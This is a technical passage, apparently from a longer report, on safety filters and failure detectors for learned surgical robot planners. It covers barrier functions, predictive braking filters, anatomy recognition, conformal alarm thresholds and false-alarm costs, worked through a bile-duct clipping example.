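Surgical robots had software limits around anatomy long before learned planners. *SlicerROS2* (2025) defines a virtual fixture as a constraint that a robot communicates to its operator through force and position signals. A forbidden-region fixture keeps the operator out of a restricted area, while a guidance fixture helps the operator follow a path. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Rosenberg, which *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) cites. Stryker's Mako robot uses a forbidden region to limit the depth of bone cuts in knee replacements.

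*Robot-Assisted Deep Venous Thrombosis Ultrasound Examination using Virtual Fixture* (2024) divides a virtual fixture into definition, evaluation and enforcement. Connolly, Ungi and colleagues (2025), in *Touching the tumor boundary*, built all three parts for breast tumour removal. To define the zone, an operator outlined the tumour on about 15 ultrasound slices, and software wrapped a closed surface around the outlines. A sensor on a needle in the tumour tracked its movement. A separate program evaluated contact between the blade and the zone 1,000 times a second. To enforce the limit, a small robot arm holding the blade pushed back with a force proportional to how far the user had gone past the surface, up to 3.3 N. The 4 mm margin consisted of a 2 mm clinical margin and a tracking error of 1–2 mm.

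Six users tested the system on wax models. Two of them left much less tumour behind with the fixture than without it, and the others showed little or no difference. In the final round, the average removal took 13.9 minutes with the fixture and 9.8 without it, partly because users spent time feeling for the boundary. They also removed slightly more of the model with the fixture, 17.5% compared with 15.2%. The sample is too small to establish a benefit, but the extra time and tissue removed are typical of a margin.

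A learned planner has no hand for the robot to push back on, so the gate has to enforce a fixture by changing the position or velocity command. Handheld surgical robots have the same problem because they have no fixed base to push against. Ho, MacLachlan and Riviere (2026), in *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation*, describe each constraint with one function:

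φ = ±(ρ − ρ₀)

Here ρ is the distance between a feature of the robot and a feature of the environment, and ρ₀ is the threshold. The plus sign gives a keep-out zone and the minus sign a keep-in zone. The motion is permitted while φ is zero or more. In the clip example, the rule that the jaws may close only within 3 mm of the mark is a keep-in constraint, and the no-go zone around the main bile duct is a keep-out constraint.

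An earlier method for handheld robots could apply only the nearest constraint, so the user lost guidance whenever a safety limit was active. Ho and colleagues treat safety as a strict condition and guidance as a preference, which they relax gradually when the robot cannot satisfy both. On an artificial task, their method reduced the rate of safety violations more than 100-fold compared with the baselines. It also avoided the threefold loss of accuracy caused by enforcing safety alone.

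### The barrier condition

A plain no-go zone has no effect until the tip reaches its edge, where the robot may be moving too fast to stop. A control barrier function slows the approach in advance. It requires a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive in the permitted region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The permitted region, h(x) ≥ 0, is called the safe set. The gate then requires that

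dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive gain. To see why this keeps the robot in the safe set, multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate:

d/dt (h·e^(γt)) = (dh/dt + γh)·e^(γt) ≥ 0

The product therefore never falls below its starting value, which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt)

If h starts positive, it can shrink towards zero but never become negative. The robot may approach the edge of the zone, but only at a speed that falls in proportion to the remaining distance.

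In the clip example, let d be the distance from the tip to the no-go zone and let the margin be 1 mm, which is enough to brake from full speed. Then h = d − 1 mm. If the tip moves straight towards the zone at speed v, dh/dt is −v and the condition becomes

v ≤ γ(d − 1 mm)

With a gain of 5 per second and the tip 4 mm from the zone, h is 3 mm and the speed limit is 5 × 3 = 15 mm/s. If the map may be wrong by 2 mm, the gate must treat the zone as 2 mm closer. Then h is 1 mm, and the limit falls to 5 mm/s.

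| Distance to the mapped zone | Speed limit with an exact map | Speed limit with 2 mm of map error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 mm | 20 mm/s (the general limit) | 20 mm/s |
| 5 mm | 20 mm/s | 10 mm/s |
| 4 mm | 15 mm/s | 5 mm/s |
| 3 mm | 10 mm/s | 0 |
| 2 mm | 5 mm/s | retreat at 5 mm/s |

Map error therefore limits both how fast the clip applier can approach and how close it can get. With an error of 2 mm, it cannot come within 3 mm of the mapped zone. If breathing moves the duct towards the tip at 5 mm/s, h also shrinks at that rate, and the speed limit falls to γh − 5 mm/s. At a distance of 4 mm, the tip may then approach at up to 10 mm/s with an exact map, but not at all with 2 mm of error.

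In the last row of the table, new tracking data shift the zone so that the tip is suddenly inside the margin, and the condition requires the tip to retreat. Retreating could be hazardous if the jaws are around the duct, so in that case the gate should stop the tip and alert the surgeon.

The robot's maximum deceleration, 200 mm/s², limits how high the gain γ can be. When the tip moves at the permitted speed v, it has to decelerate at γv. At 20 mm/s, a gain of 5 requires 100 mm/s² and a gain of 10 requires the full 200 mm/s². With a gain above 10, the robot cannot slow down from that speed as quickly as the condition requires.

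The proof also assumes that the gate updates the speed continuously. If the gate holds a speed for a time Δt, the tip can move γhΔt towards the edge, which is more than the remaining distance h if γΔt exceeds 1. At 1 kHz, γΔt is only 0.005, but it would be 1.5 for a gate that checked once per chunk, every 300 ms. Such a gate would allow 15 mm/s at a distance of 4 mm, and the tip would travel 4.5 mm before the next check, ending half a millimetre inside the zone. A server gate can avoid this by calculating the distance and speed limit for each step of the chunk.

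### The nearest permitted command

In three dimensions, a command can violate the condition in one direction and be harmless in others. A safety filter looks for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Suppose the robot moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes how the state changes without a command, and g describes the command's effect. The filter then solves this problem in each cycle:

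minimise |u − u_p|²

subject to ∇h·(f + g·u) + γh ≥ 0

Here u_p is the planner's command and ∇h is the direction in which h grows fastest. Because the objective is quadratic and the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same linear form of the condition for mobile robots.

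If the robot simply follows velocity commands and there is only one zone, the solution fits on one line. When u_p already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise it adds just enough velocity away from the zone:

u = u_p − ∇h·(∇h·u_p + γh)/|∇h|²

Suppose the planner proposes 16 mm/s towards the zone and 12 mm/s sideways, a total of 20 mm/s. With an exact map and a distance of 4 mm, the filter reduces the speed towards the zone to 15 mm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. With 2 mm of map error, it reduces the speed towards the zone to 5 mm/s. The tip then moves at 13 mm/s, about 30 degrees away from the planned direction, so even the smallest permissible change to the command can alter the path considerably.

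Further zones, other instruments and the speed limit each add a condition. If the zones are stationary and the tip is outside all the margins, keeping the tip still satisfies every condition, so a solution always exists. If tissue moves towards the tip from two sides, there may be no solution, so the gate needs a defined response for when the solver fails.

A filter can also leave the robot stuck. If the planner commands motion straight toward a zone, there is no sideways component, so the tip slows and stops at the edge while the planner keeps commanding it forward. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) examines this problem for a round obstacle and linear controllers. In that setting, such a resting point always exists, and at best it is unstable, so that a small disturbance can dislodge the robot. In one simulation, the controller got stuck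 from a range of starting positions, but it always reached the goal after being trained together with the filter. A stalled robot violates no limit, so the gate should treat a lack of progress for, say, one second as a refusal.

### The Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy study

Hu and colleagues' barrier filter, published in March 2026, uses a small neural network to supply f and g. The network is a neural ordinary differential equation, so it outputs rates of change, and it has a single hidden layer of 64 units. They trained it on 100 demonstrations per task.

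They then measured its largest errors while the surgical policies ran. One error, E₁, concerns the predicted rate of change and the other, E₂, the predicted next state. The robust version of the condition subtracts the first error and has to hold for every state y within the second error of the measured one:

∇h(y)·(f + g·u) − |∇h(y)|·E₁ + γh(y) ≥ 0

In the one-dimensional example, a state error has the same effect as a map error. A rate error of 2 mm/s would lower the limit further, from 5 to 3 mm/s.

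The filter enforces this condition for two barriers. The spatial barrier keeps the tip out of a sphere or cylinder. The behavioural barrier keeps the robot's state within a fixed distance of the nearest demonstrated state, because the learned model is less reliable elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter in a simulator with three kinds of policy. The first used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, guided by demonstrations. The second was a diffusion policy, which learns from demonstrations and produces motion by refining random noise in several steps. The third was a conventional controller that follows a given path. The four tasks were reaching a needle, picking one up, retrieving gauze and transferring a block between pegs. They ran each combination of policy, task and zone 60 times. The table gives percentages without and with the filter. Safe success means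 that the robot completed the task without entering the zone.

| Task and zone | Reinforcement learning: collisions | Safe success | Diffusion policy: collisions | Safe success | Path follower: collisions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach needle, cylinder | 50 → 0 | 50 → 100 | 58 → 12 | 42 → 50 | 92 → 17 | 8 → 27 |
| Retrieve gauze, cylinder | 72 → 0 | 12 → 68 | 75 → 18 | 13 → 20 | 98 → 0 | 2 → 98 |
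| Pick needle, cylinder | 98 → 0 | 0 → 87 | 100 → 5 | 0 → 12 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 88 |
| Transfer block, cylinder | 57 → 0 | 32 → 65 | 100 → 10 | 0 → 65 | 68 → 8 | 12 → 20 |
| Reach needle, sphere | 70 → 0 | 30 → 100 | 82 → 7 | 18 → 45 | 92 → 0 | 8 → 100 |
| Retrieve gauze, sphere | 50 → 0 | 40 → 82 | 83 → 2 | 7 → 28 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 100 |
| Pick needle, sphere | 98 → 0 | 0 → 62 | 97 → 2 | 3 → 12 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 87 |
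| Transfer block, sphere | 58 → 0 | 27 → 55 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 97 | 47 → 0 | 17 → 22 |

With the filter, the reinforcement learning policy had no collisions in 480 runs, and its average safe success rate rose from 24% to 77%. The diffusion policy's average collision rate fell from 87% to 7%, but its safe success rate reached only 41%. The study also reports success regardless of collisions, but these figures are the same with and without the filter. Some are lower than the same method's safe success rate, which is impossible if both describe the same runs, so they are of little use for judging how much the filter reduces overall success.

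As expected, raising the gain from 5 to 25 in a test with a straight path roughly halved the average safe margin, because the tip could approach the zone faster.

On the da Vinci Research Kit, Hu and colleagues used the reinforcement learning policy without retraining it and placed a virtual spherical or cylindrical zone between the instrument and its target. Over 10 trials, the policy entered the zone every time without the filter and never with it. With so few trials, the true rate of entry with the filter could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In another test, on an artificial lung, the path follower went around a spherical zone with a 90 mm radius and then returned to its cutting path.

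### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if it starts safe, but they report collisions in up to 18% of filtered runs. At least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed in those runs.

The weakest assumption is probably that the measured errors are upper bounds. They are only the largest errors seen so far, and the next run may produce a larger one. The proof relies on the behavioural barrier to prevent this, but staying near the demonstrations only makes large errors less likely. The barrier allowed a distance of up to 0.5 from a demonstrated state, in a measure that combines position and angle. If positions are in metres, as the study's path lengths are, this limit barely restricts an instrument that works within a few centimetres.

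The measured errors also depend on the policy. They were between 0.4 and 1.3 with the path follower and below 0.07 with the filtered learned policies. A team that retrains its planner therefore has to measure the errors again, which makes the gate less independent of the planner.

The proof treats time as continuous, while a real controller holds each command for a short period. The quadratic programme contains no limits on speed or acceleration, so its solution may be a command the robot cannot carry out. Both barriers apply only to the state of the instrument's tip, so the shaft could pass through a zone without violating either.

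For surgery, the most important assumption is that the zone is in the right place. Hu and colleagues leave detecting zones from images to future work.

### States that the policy never saw

The diffusion policy's results in the table show that filtering can also keep the robot from finishing its task. On the needle-picking task with a cylinder, the robot avoided the zone but never completed the task in 83% of filtered runs. It collided in 5% and succeeded in 12%. Without a zone in the way, the same policy succeeds 99% of the time.

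Hu and colleagues do not investigate why, but a likely reason is that the filter moves the instrument to places the demonstrations never covered. A policy that learns by imitation has no examples of how to continue from there, so it may propose a poor motion, which the filter also alters, taking the robot even further from the demonstrations. The reinforcement learning policy coped better, perhaps because trial and error had exposed it to a wider range of states.

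Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, address this problem with path-consistent filtering. Their filter changes only the speed along the planned path and never the path itself. It is a type of predictive filter, which means that it checks whether the robot could still reach a safe state after the next motion. The method has four steps:

1. Software turns the policy's whole action chunk into a smooth trajectory within the robot's speed, acceleration and jerk limits.
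2. In each safety cycle, the filter appends a braking motion along the same path to the next short piece of this trajectory.
3. It calculates all the space that the robot and any moving objects could occupy during this time, allowing for measurement errors and the objects' maximum speeds.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the robot carries out the next piece. Otherwise it follows the last braking motion that passed the check.

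The robot therefore always has a verified way to stop. In the clip example, the predictive filter would let the tip travel at its full speed of 20 mm/s when 4 mm from the zone, where the barrier allows only 5 mm/s. Braking from 20 mm/s takes 1 mm, which leaves enough room even with 2 mm of map error. However, the predictive filter relies on the brakes working exactly as modelled, while the barrier has already slowed the tip before it needs to brake.

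Römer and colleagues compared their method with a barrier filter on three simulated tasks in which a ball moved across the robot's workspace. Over 100 runs per task, the average success rate was 4% with the barrier filter and 69% with path-consistent filtering that ruled out all contact. A version that allowed gentle contact reached 72%. The same trajectories reached 70% without any filter, so braking barely affected the success rate. A version that handled one action at a time, instead of planning from the whole chunk, reached only 41–44%.

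They then tested a real robot arm that sorted blocks next to a person's moving hand. It succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with path-consistent filtering and 43% with the barrier filter. Across all their physical tests, unfiltered policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and the filtered ones never were. Filtering hardly changed the success rate, which went from 79% to 80%. A safety check took 0.2 ms on average, fast enough for a 1 kHz loop, and computing a new trajectory took about 5 ms. The physical comparison is probably fairer than the simulated one, because the barrier filter succeeded in only 4% of simulated runs and may be badly suited to those tasks.

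For braking to be harmless, the policy must also work when the robot slows down. Römer and colleagues therefore left velocity out of their policy's inputs. The Dresden policy meets this condition because it uses only the current image pair. Yee and colleagues' policy uses two frames from the last 0.2 seconds, which indirectly reveal the speed, so braking might cause it to make errors.

A more serious limitation in surgery is that the robot may stop and never resume. If the planned path crosses the no-go zone, the robot stops in front of it and waits for a better plan, which may never come. It can continue after a person's hand moves away, but the main bile duct stays in place. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work. In the trials on the da Vinci Research Kit, every unfiltered run entered the zone, so their method would have stopped the robot every time, while the barrier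 guided it around the zone.

Even so, stopping is usually the better choice for the clip applier. A detour takes the instrument through tissue that neither the planner nor the surgeon chose, and the filter has no information about that tissue unless it is on the map. A sideways correction would also conflict with the setpoint layer, which stops the robot if the tip strays more than 1 mm from the approved path. A reasonable compromise is for the server to correct a path by a fraction of a millimetre before approving it, and to refuse any path that needs a larger change.

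### Learned filters

Barriers and braking checks need a formula for what is unsafe. Distance to a zone can be written as a formula, but there is no simple formula for whether a grasp will slip or tissue will tear. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an established approach, calculates every state from which the robot can still avoid failure. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, so for complicated systems researchers train a network to approximate the result or to correct the commands directly.

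Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, did the latter for a robot hand with 16 joints that turns objects without dropping them. Their filter is a network that adds a correction δ to each command. In training, it earns a reward for every step in which the hand still holds the object:

r = 1/(1 + w|δ|²/n)

Here n is the number of joints, and w sets the penalty for correcting the policy's commands. The larger w is, the less the filter changes them. Users can adjust w without retraining.

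On the real hand, with motion capture tracking the objects, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With a depth camera instead of motion capture, drops fell from 88 to 46 and success from 71.8% to 66.7%. The filter helped least with a wineglass that the camera tracked poorly, reducing drops only from 51 to 40.

Learned filters differ widely in how conservative they are. In a simulated test with a rubber duck, the correction network halved the drop rate from 9.1% to 4.5% and lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. A learned reachability filter with a similar drop rate lowered the success rate by ten points. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes an extreme case, a filter that works from camera images and keeps a robot from spilling a bag's contents by preventing it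 from lifting the bag.

Analytic filters can be just as restrictive, but the cause is easier to find. In the clip example, 2 mm of map error reduces the permitted speed by two thirds, and a team can recover that speed with a more accurate tracker. The setting w controls how cautious the correction network is, but nobody can convert it into a distance from a duct or a force on tissue.

The larger difference is that a team can prove more about a barrier than about a learned filter. A reviewer can check the barrier's derivation, the few lines of code that implement it and the source of each error bound. Formal tools can also verify some virtual fixtures mathematically. The evidence for a learned filter comes from trials, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that such filters give up guarantees. Their filter prevented 12 of 16 drops, a miss rate of one in four. If a surgical gate missed errors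 at that rate, the surgeon would have to catch 92% of the remaining errors to reach the combined miss rate of 1 in 50 assumed in the hazard analysis.

Trial results also apply only to similar conditions. When Chuang and colleagues used their robot hand for longer tasks outside its training, the filter seemed to reduce the success rate. The robot picked up a duck and placed it upright in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and in 3 of 10 with it. The filter is specific to one object and one policy, so each planner update would require a new filter and new tests.

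*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) describes a different design, in which a network estimates the risk of each action. The filter accepts low-risk actions, adjusts moderately risky ones and hands control to a recovery policy when the risk is high. In simulation, it reduced the collision rate from 70% to zero for a robot arm, but only from 65% to 41% in a large maze. The results suggest that such a filter's performance on one task does not predict its performance on another.

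A learned filter can still be useful in a surgical gate, for instance by slowing the clip applier when its grip on a clip looks insecure. It should come before the analytic checks, such as those for speed, pivot and no-go zones, so that they also apply to its corrections. For example, a correction that secures the clip could also move the tip towards the main bile duct. Chuang and colleagues similarly limit the corrected command to fixed bounds, whatever the network's output.

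## Checking the anatomy and the planner's reliability

A clip applier can approach slowly, stay outside every mapped no-go zone and still close its clip on the wrong duct. Surgeons make this mistake too. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reports major bile duct injuries in about 0.15–0.36% of laparoscopic gallbladder removals. It cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97% to visual misperception and only a few to poor technique alone. To catch such errors, a gate needs evidence about the tissue and about whether the planner can handle the current scene.

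### Preconditions for each step

A precondition is a condition that must hold before a surgical step may begin. Before the jaws close in the clip example, the gate could require all of the following:

| Precondition | Source of evidence | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon has selected clipping | Console | The planner skips ahead |
| The jaws are open and hold a clip | Instrument sensors | Closing without a clip |
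| The tip is within 3 mm of the surgeon's mark | Tracker and joint readings | Wrong site |
| The surgeon has exposed the duct fully | Surgeon, possibly software | Clipping before the anatomy is clear |
| The tip and duct are visible in a recent image | Endoscope and joint readings | Smoke, blood or a frozen picture |
| The planner's outputs look normal | Failure detector | A scene the planner cannot handle |

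The gate has to check these conditions when the jaws start to close, because they may have changed since the planner sent its chunk. If a check returns no result, the gate should treat that condition as unmet. But each condition also adds false refusals. If each of the six wrongly fails for 2% of correct clips, independently of the others, the gate refuses 11% of them.

Researchers first tried step-specific checks on teleoperated robots. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) proposed warning the surgeon when a movement violated a constraint of the current subtask, but its evidence came from non-experts performing a few trials of one bench task. In *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) trained a network to recognise the current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue, from the robot's movements. A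 second network, specific to that gesture, then classified the movement as safe or unsafe.

The monitor's F1 score was 0.88 for artificial faults during block transfer on a Raven II and 0.76 for human errors during bench suturing on a da Vinci. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The monitor used no images, so it could catch an awkward needle movement but not a smooth approach to the wrong duct.

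Phase recognition works on a coarser scale. Software determines from the video whether the surgeon is still dissecting or is ready to clip, and the gate accepts a clipping motion only when the surgeon is ready. A phase recogniser may not work with new equipment. Yee and colleagues' recogniser failed with the endoscope they used in live rabbits. Even a correct phase does not identify the duct, so the gate should still require the surgeon to select the step, and the recogniser should only be able to make the gate refuse more motions.

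### The critical view of safety

Guidelines ask surgeons to establish the critical view of safety before they clip anything. It has three criteria:

- The hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the liver and the main duct from the liver, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the cystic plate, the surface that attaches it to the liver.
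- Two, and only two, structures enter the gallbladder.

Software can assess these criteria from the endoscope video. The system in *Automated Assessment of Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023) locates the anatomy around the gallbladder and applies rules to it, while many other systems use a network trained to predict the three criteria. According to *CasCVS-Net* (2026), the cystic plate and the hepatocystic triangle are still hard to locate and outline.

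Reported accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* lists a study of 40 cases in which the software always agreed with three surgeons. Results are much weaker on the SAGES CVS Challenge, a public competition with 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) reports that the best entry reached a mean average precision of 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a high score means the software ranks frames that meet a criterion above those that do not.

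A gate requires a yes-or-no decision, so Xiang and colleagues studied how to derive one from such scores. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each challenge video, which covers the 90 seconds before the first clip. A video was sufficient if a majority accepted each criterion. Only 62 of the 300 test videos were sufficient, although the surgeon went on to place a clip in every case. The researchers called an insufficient video disputed if one of its three experts had accepted all the criteria.

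The study compared two thresholds for confirming the view. The standard one is meant to confirm at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. The stricter one also applies the 10% limit separately to disputed videos, to groups of videos by country and equipment vendor, and to confirmations that come too early.

| Result on the test videos | Standard threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
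| Insufficient videos confirmed | 25 of 238 | 7 of 238 |
| Disputed videos confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Sufficient videos confirmed, and not too early | 22 of 62 | 6 of 62 |
| Confirmations that were correct | 29 of 54 | 8 of 15 |

The standard threshold came close to its average limit but confirmed eight of the disputed videos (21%). In five of those eight, the panel had not accepted that two and only two structures entered the gallbladder, the criterion most directly tied to clipping the wrong duct.

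A more accurate network could make this worse. Let F be the share of insufficient videos that the software wrongly confirms, and π the disputed share of all insufficient videos. Then

F_disputed = (F_all − (1 − π)·F_clear) / π

Disputed videos made up 27% of the training set (π). Suppose the team keeps the overall error rate (F_all) at 10%, and a better network halves the error rate on clear cases from 6% to 3%. The team can then lower the threshold, which raises the error rate on disputed videos from 21% to 29%. Xiang and colleagues found this pattern across 11 networks, but their uncertainty range included no effect.

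These results are too weak for a gate to rely on. If a confirmation alone unlocked the jaws, about half of the unlocked clips would go ahead without an adequate view. If the gate blocked every clip that lacked a confirmation, at the standard threshold it would stop 33 of the 62 clips that had an adequate view. Xiang and colleagues treat a confirmation as advice that does not authorise clipping. Their study is a preprint from one group whose members all list a device company as an affiliation, and its sample of 39 disputed videos is small.

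Other networks mark areas of the image instead of judging the whole view. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trained one on 73 videos to highlight an alert zone around the bile duct. A gate could treat such a zone as a no-go zone in its geometric checks. Using the same method to mark where the robot may cut would be riskier. The systematic review lists a network whose safe zones had a precision of 48%, so about half of what it marked as safe lay outside the zone expert surgeons had drawn.

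Few of these systems have undergone difficult tests. Of the 39 studies that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 used only offline or internal tests. Eight tested the software on later patients, on outside data or at several centres, six showed that it could run during operations, and one followed it after deployment. None showed a reduction in bile duct injuries.

### Smoke, blood and a lost view

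Smoke from electrosurgery or blood on the lens can hide the anatomy, and a network's output may still have a high confidence score. In the survey for *Expert Consensus on Criteria for the Automated Assessment of Laparoscopic Camera Navigation* (2026), surgeons rated field of view, focus and centring as the most important aspects of camera work. A gate can measure simple versions of these, using signals such as contrast and sharpness, which fall in smoke. It can also use the joint readings to calculate where the instrument tip should appear in the image, and block the motion if the tip is not visible there.

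A frozen picture is harder to notice because it can look clear. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned failure detector on the da Vinci Research Kit, including with a frozen camera. With a camera on the instrument's wrist, the detector caught 9 of 10 freezes but took 1.7 seconds on average, long enough for the clip applier to travel 34 mm. The published methods used for comparison caught at most one.

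A few lines of code can do better by having the gate stop the robot after three identical frames, since sensor noise means that two live frames are almost never identical. At 30 Hz, this takes about 100 ms, during which the robot travels about 2 mm. Huang and colleagues also note that dedicated checks may be enough for simple sensor faults.

### Detecting a failing policy

Even a clear image may show a scene that the policy cannot handle. Run-time failure detection calculates a score while the robot works and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

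Some scores measure disagreement among sampled actions. Many policies generate motion from random noise, so one image can produce several different chunks. If the chunks scatter widely, the policy is probably unsure. But the spread alone can mislead. Suppose that four of eight sampled chunks approach the duct from the left and four from the right. The spread is large, although each chunk may be a sensible plan. Entropy separates the two cases better. The software divides the space into bins, calculates the share pᵢ of chunks that fall into each one, and computes

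H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equal groups give an entropy of 1 bit, while eight chunks in eight different bins give 3 bits.

Sampling takes time, however. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) timed an earlier method called STAC, which samples 256 chunks at each step and compares them with the previous ones. Each step took 1.45 seconds on a graphics processor, long enough for almost five new chunks to arrive in the clip example.

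Other scores measure distance from the training data. In random network distillation, one network g has fixed random weights. Engineers train a second network f to reproduce g's output on observations o from successful runs. The score is

s(o) = |f(o) − g(o)|

The two outputs nearly match on familiar images but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, because f was not trained on such images. But *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. For example, a policy may perform well on a patient whose liver has an unusual colour.

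A policy can also fail in a familiar scene without any disagreement, for example by lifting the gripper after it has dropped the needle. Huang and colleagues therefore compare the result of the robot's motion with the expected result. Their network learns from successful demonstrations how the image normally changes over four steps, given the commanded motion. The score is high when the actual image is an unlikely result of that motion.

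### Conformal thresholds and exchangeability

A raw score of 3.7 has no obvious meaning, so the team needs a way to set the threshold. Conformal prediction does this with successful runs alone. The team records the highest score in each of N runs and sorts these values from s₁ to s_N. If it can tolerate a false-alarm rate of α, it sets the threshold to

λ = s_k, with k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

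The method then guarantees that

P(at least one alarm in a new successful run) ≤ α

With 19 runs and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the runs. A new successful run causes a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds this threshold. If all 20 runs are equally likely to have the highest score, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

That last step assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the runs does not affect their joint probability. A new patient, hospital or endoscope can break this assumption, and so can retraining the policy. Nineteen runs on one patient share anatomy and lighting, so they are a poor substitute for one run on each of 19 patients.

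Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs the team might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a higher false-alarm rate. For 90% confidence that the rate stays below a limit α, the team needs at least ln(0.1)/ln(1 − α) calibration cases, none of which may exceed the threshold. This gives 45 cases for a limit of 5% and 230 for 1%. Xiang and colleagues apply the same formula to their disputed videos.

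### Results on robots

Xu and colleagues compared several scores in their system, FAIL-Detect, each with a conformal threshold that varies during a run. They tested it on four simulated manipulation tasks and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Guessing would give 50%. These figures use the best score for each case, which a team could not know in advance.

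The same study shows that alarm thresholds can become unreliable when exchangeability fails. On the real robot, the researchers crumpled the towel and added an unfamiliar spatula, or used a towel of a new colour. With thresholds from the original setting, most methods performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. In simulation, however, the original thresholds still worked after the camera had moved 10 cm.

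*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which combines entropy with random network distillation and raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a short period. It was tested on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The table compares FIPER with the newer surgical detector from Huang and colleagues, who used two simulated tasks and two bench tasks with a real robot. Simulations accounted for 240 of their 320 failed runs and 40 of their 80 successful runs. Because the tests differ, only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

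| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, conformal threshold | 72% | 16% |
| FIPER, threshold without the guarantee | 91% | 35% |
| Surgical detector, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Surgical detector, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Entropy of sampled actions, surgical tasks | 29.4% | 0% |
| Disagreement among three policies, surgical tasks | 32.2% | 2.5% |

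FIPER's 16% is higher than the tolerated rate, which averaged 5.5% across the settings, probably because the tests included successful runs in changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. With the other threshold, FIPER achieves its headline result of 91% but also raises alarms in about a third of successful runs.

In the surgical tests, checking for disagreement among actions missed about two thirds of the failures. The detector from Huang and colleagues did much better with a camera on the instrument's wrist. An endoscope usually views the instruments from further away, so the fixed camera is probably the fairer comparison. With the fixed camera, the detector caught 57% of the failures that the researchers induced, but only 20% of those that the policy produced by itself.

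Even the wrist-camera version took 0.98 seconds on average to raise an alarm, and the clip applier travels about 20 mm in that time, so the system could interrupt a failing task but could not prevent the first contact with tissue. All the demonstrations came from one operator, and the tissue was synthetic. None of the 20 failure types involved a well-executed motion to the wrong structure, so the results provide little evidence about clipping the wrong duct.

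### What false alarms cost

In the clip example, a new chunk arrives every 300 ms, so ten minutes of autonomous motion involve 2,000 decisions. At a false-refusal rate of 0.5%, the gate would make ten needless stops in that time, or one a minute. If its errors were independent, it could wrongly refuse only about 1 chunk in 39,000 and still have a 95% chance of making no needless stop in ten minutes.

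Real errors tend to come in groups. Ten seconds of smoke could cause 33 refusals in a row, but the surgeon would experience them as one stop. A team should therefore count stops as well as refused chunks. The team could also require two refusals in a row before the robot stops. If errors were independent, this would reduce the ten stops to about one stop in every 20 such periods. But it would do little against smoke and would let the tip travel up to 6 mm further after a real failure. That delay might be acceptable when the anatomy score is uncertain, but not when a chunk exceeds a speed limit.

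The conformal guarantee applies to whole runs, so false alarms are counted per run. If each run is a ten-second approach, ten minutes contain 60 runs, and a 5% false-alarm rate allows an average of three needless stops.

Most alarms may also be false. At the invented rate used in the hazard analysis, the planner heads for the wrong duct in 1 of 200 clips. A detector that caught every such error but raised false alarms in 5% of the other clips would produce about 11 alarms per 200 clips, about ten of them false. Repeated false alarms may well lead a surgeon to dismiss the real one.

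### Shared blindness and independent sensing

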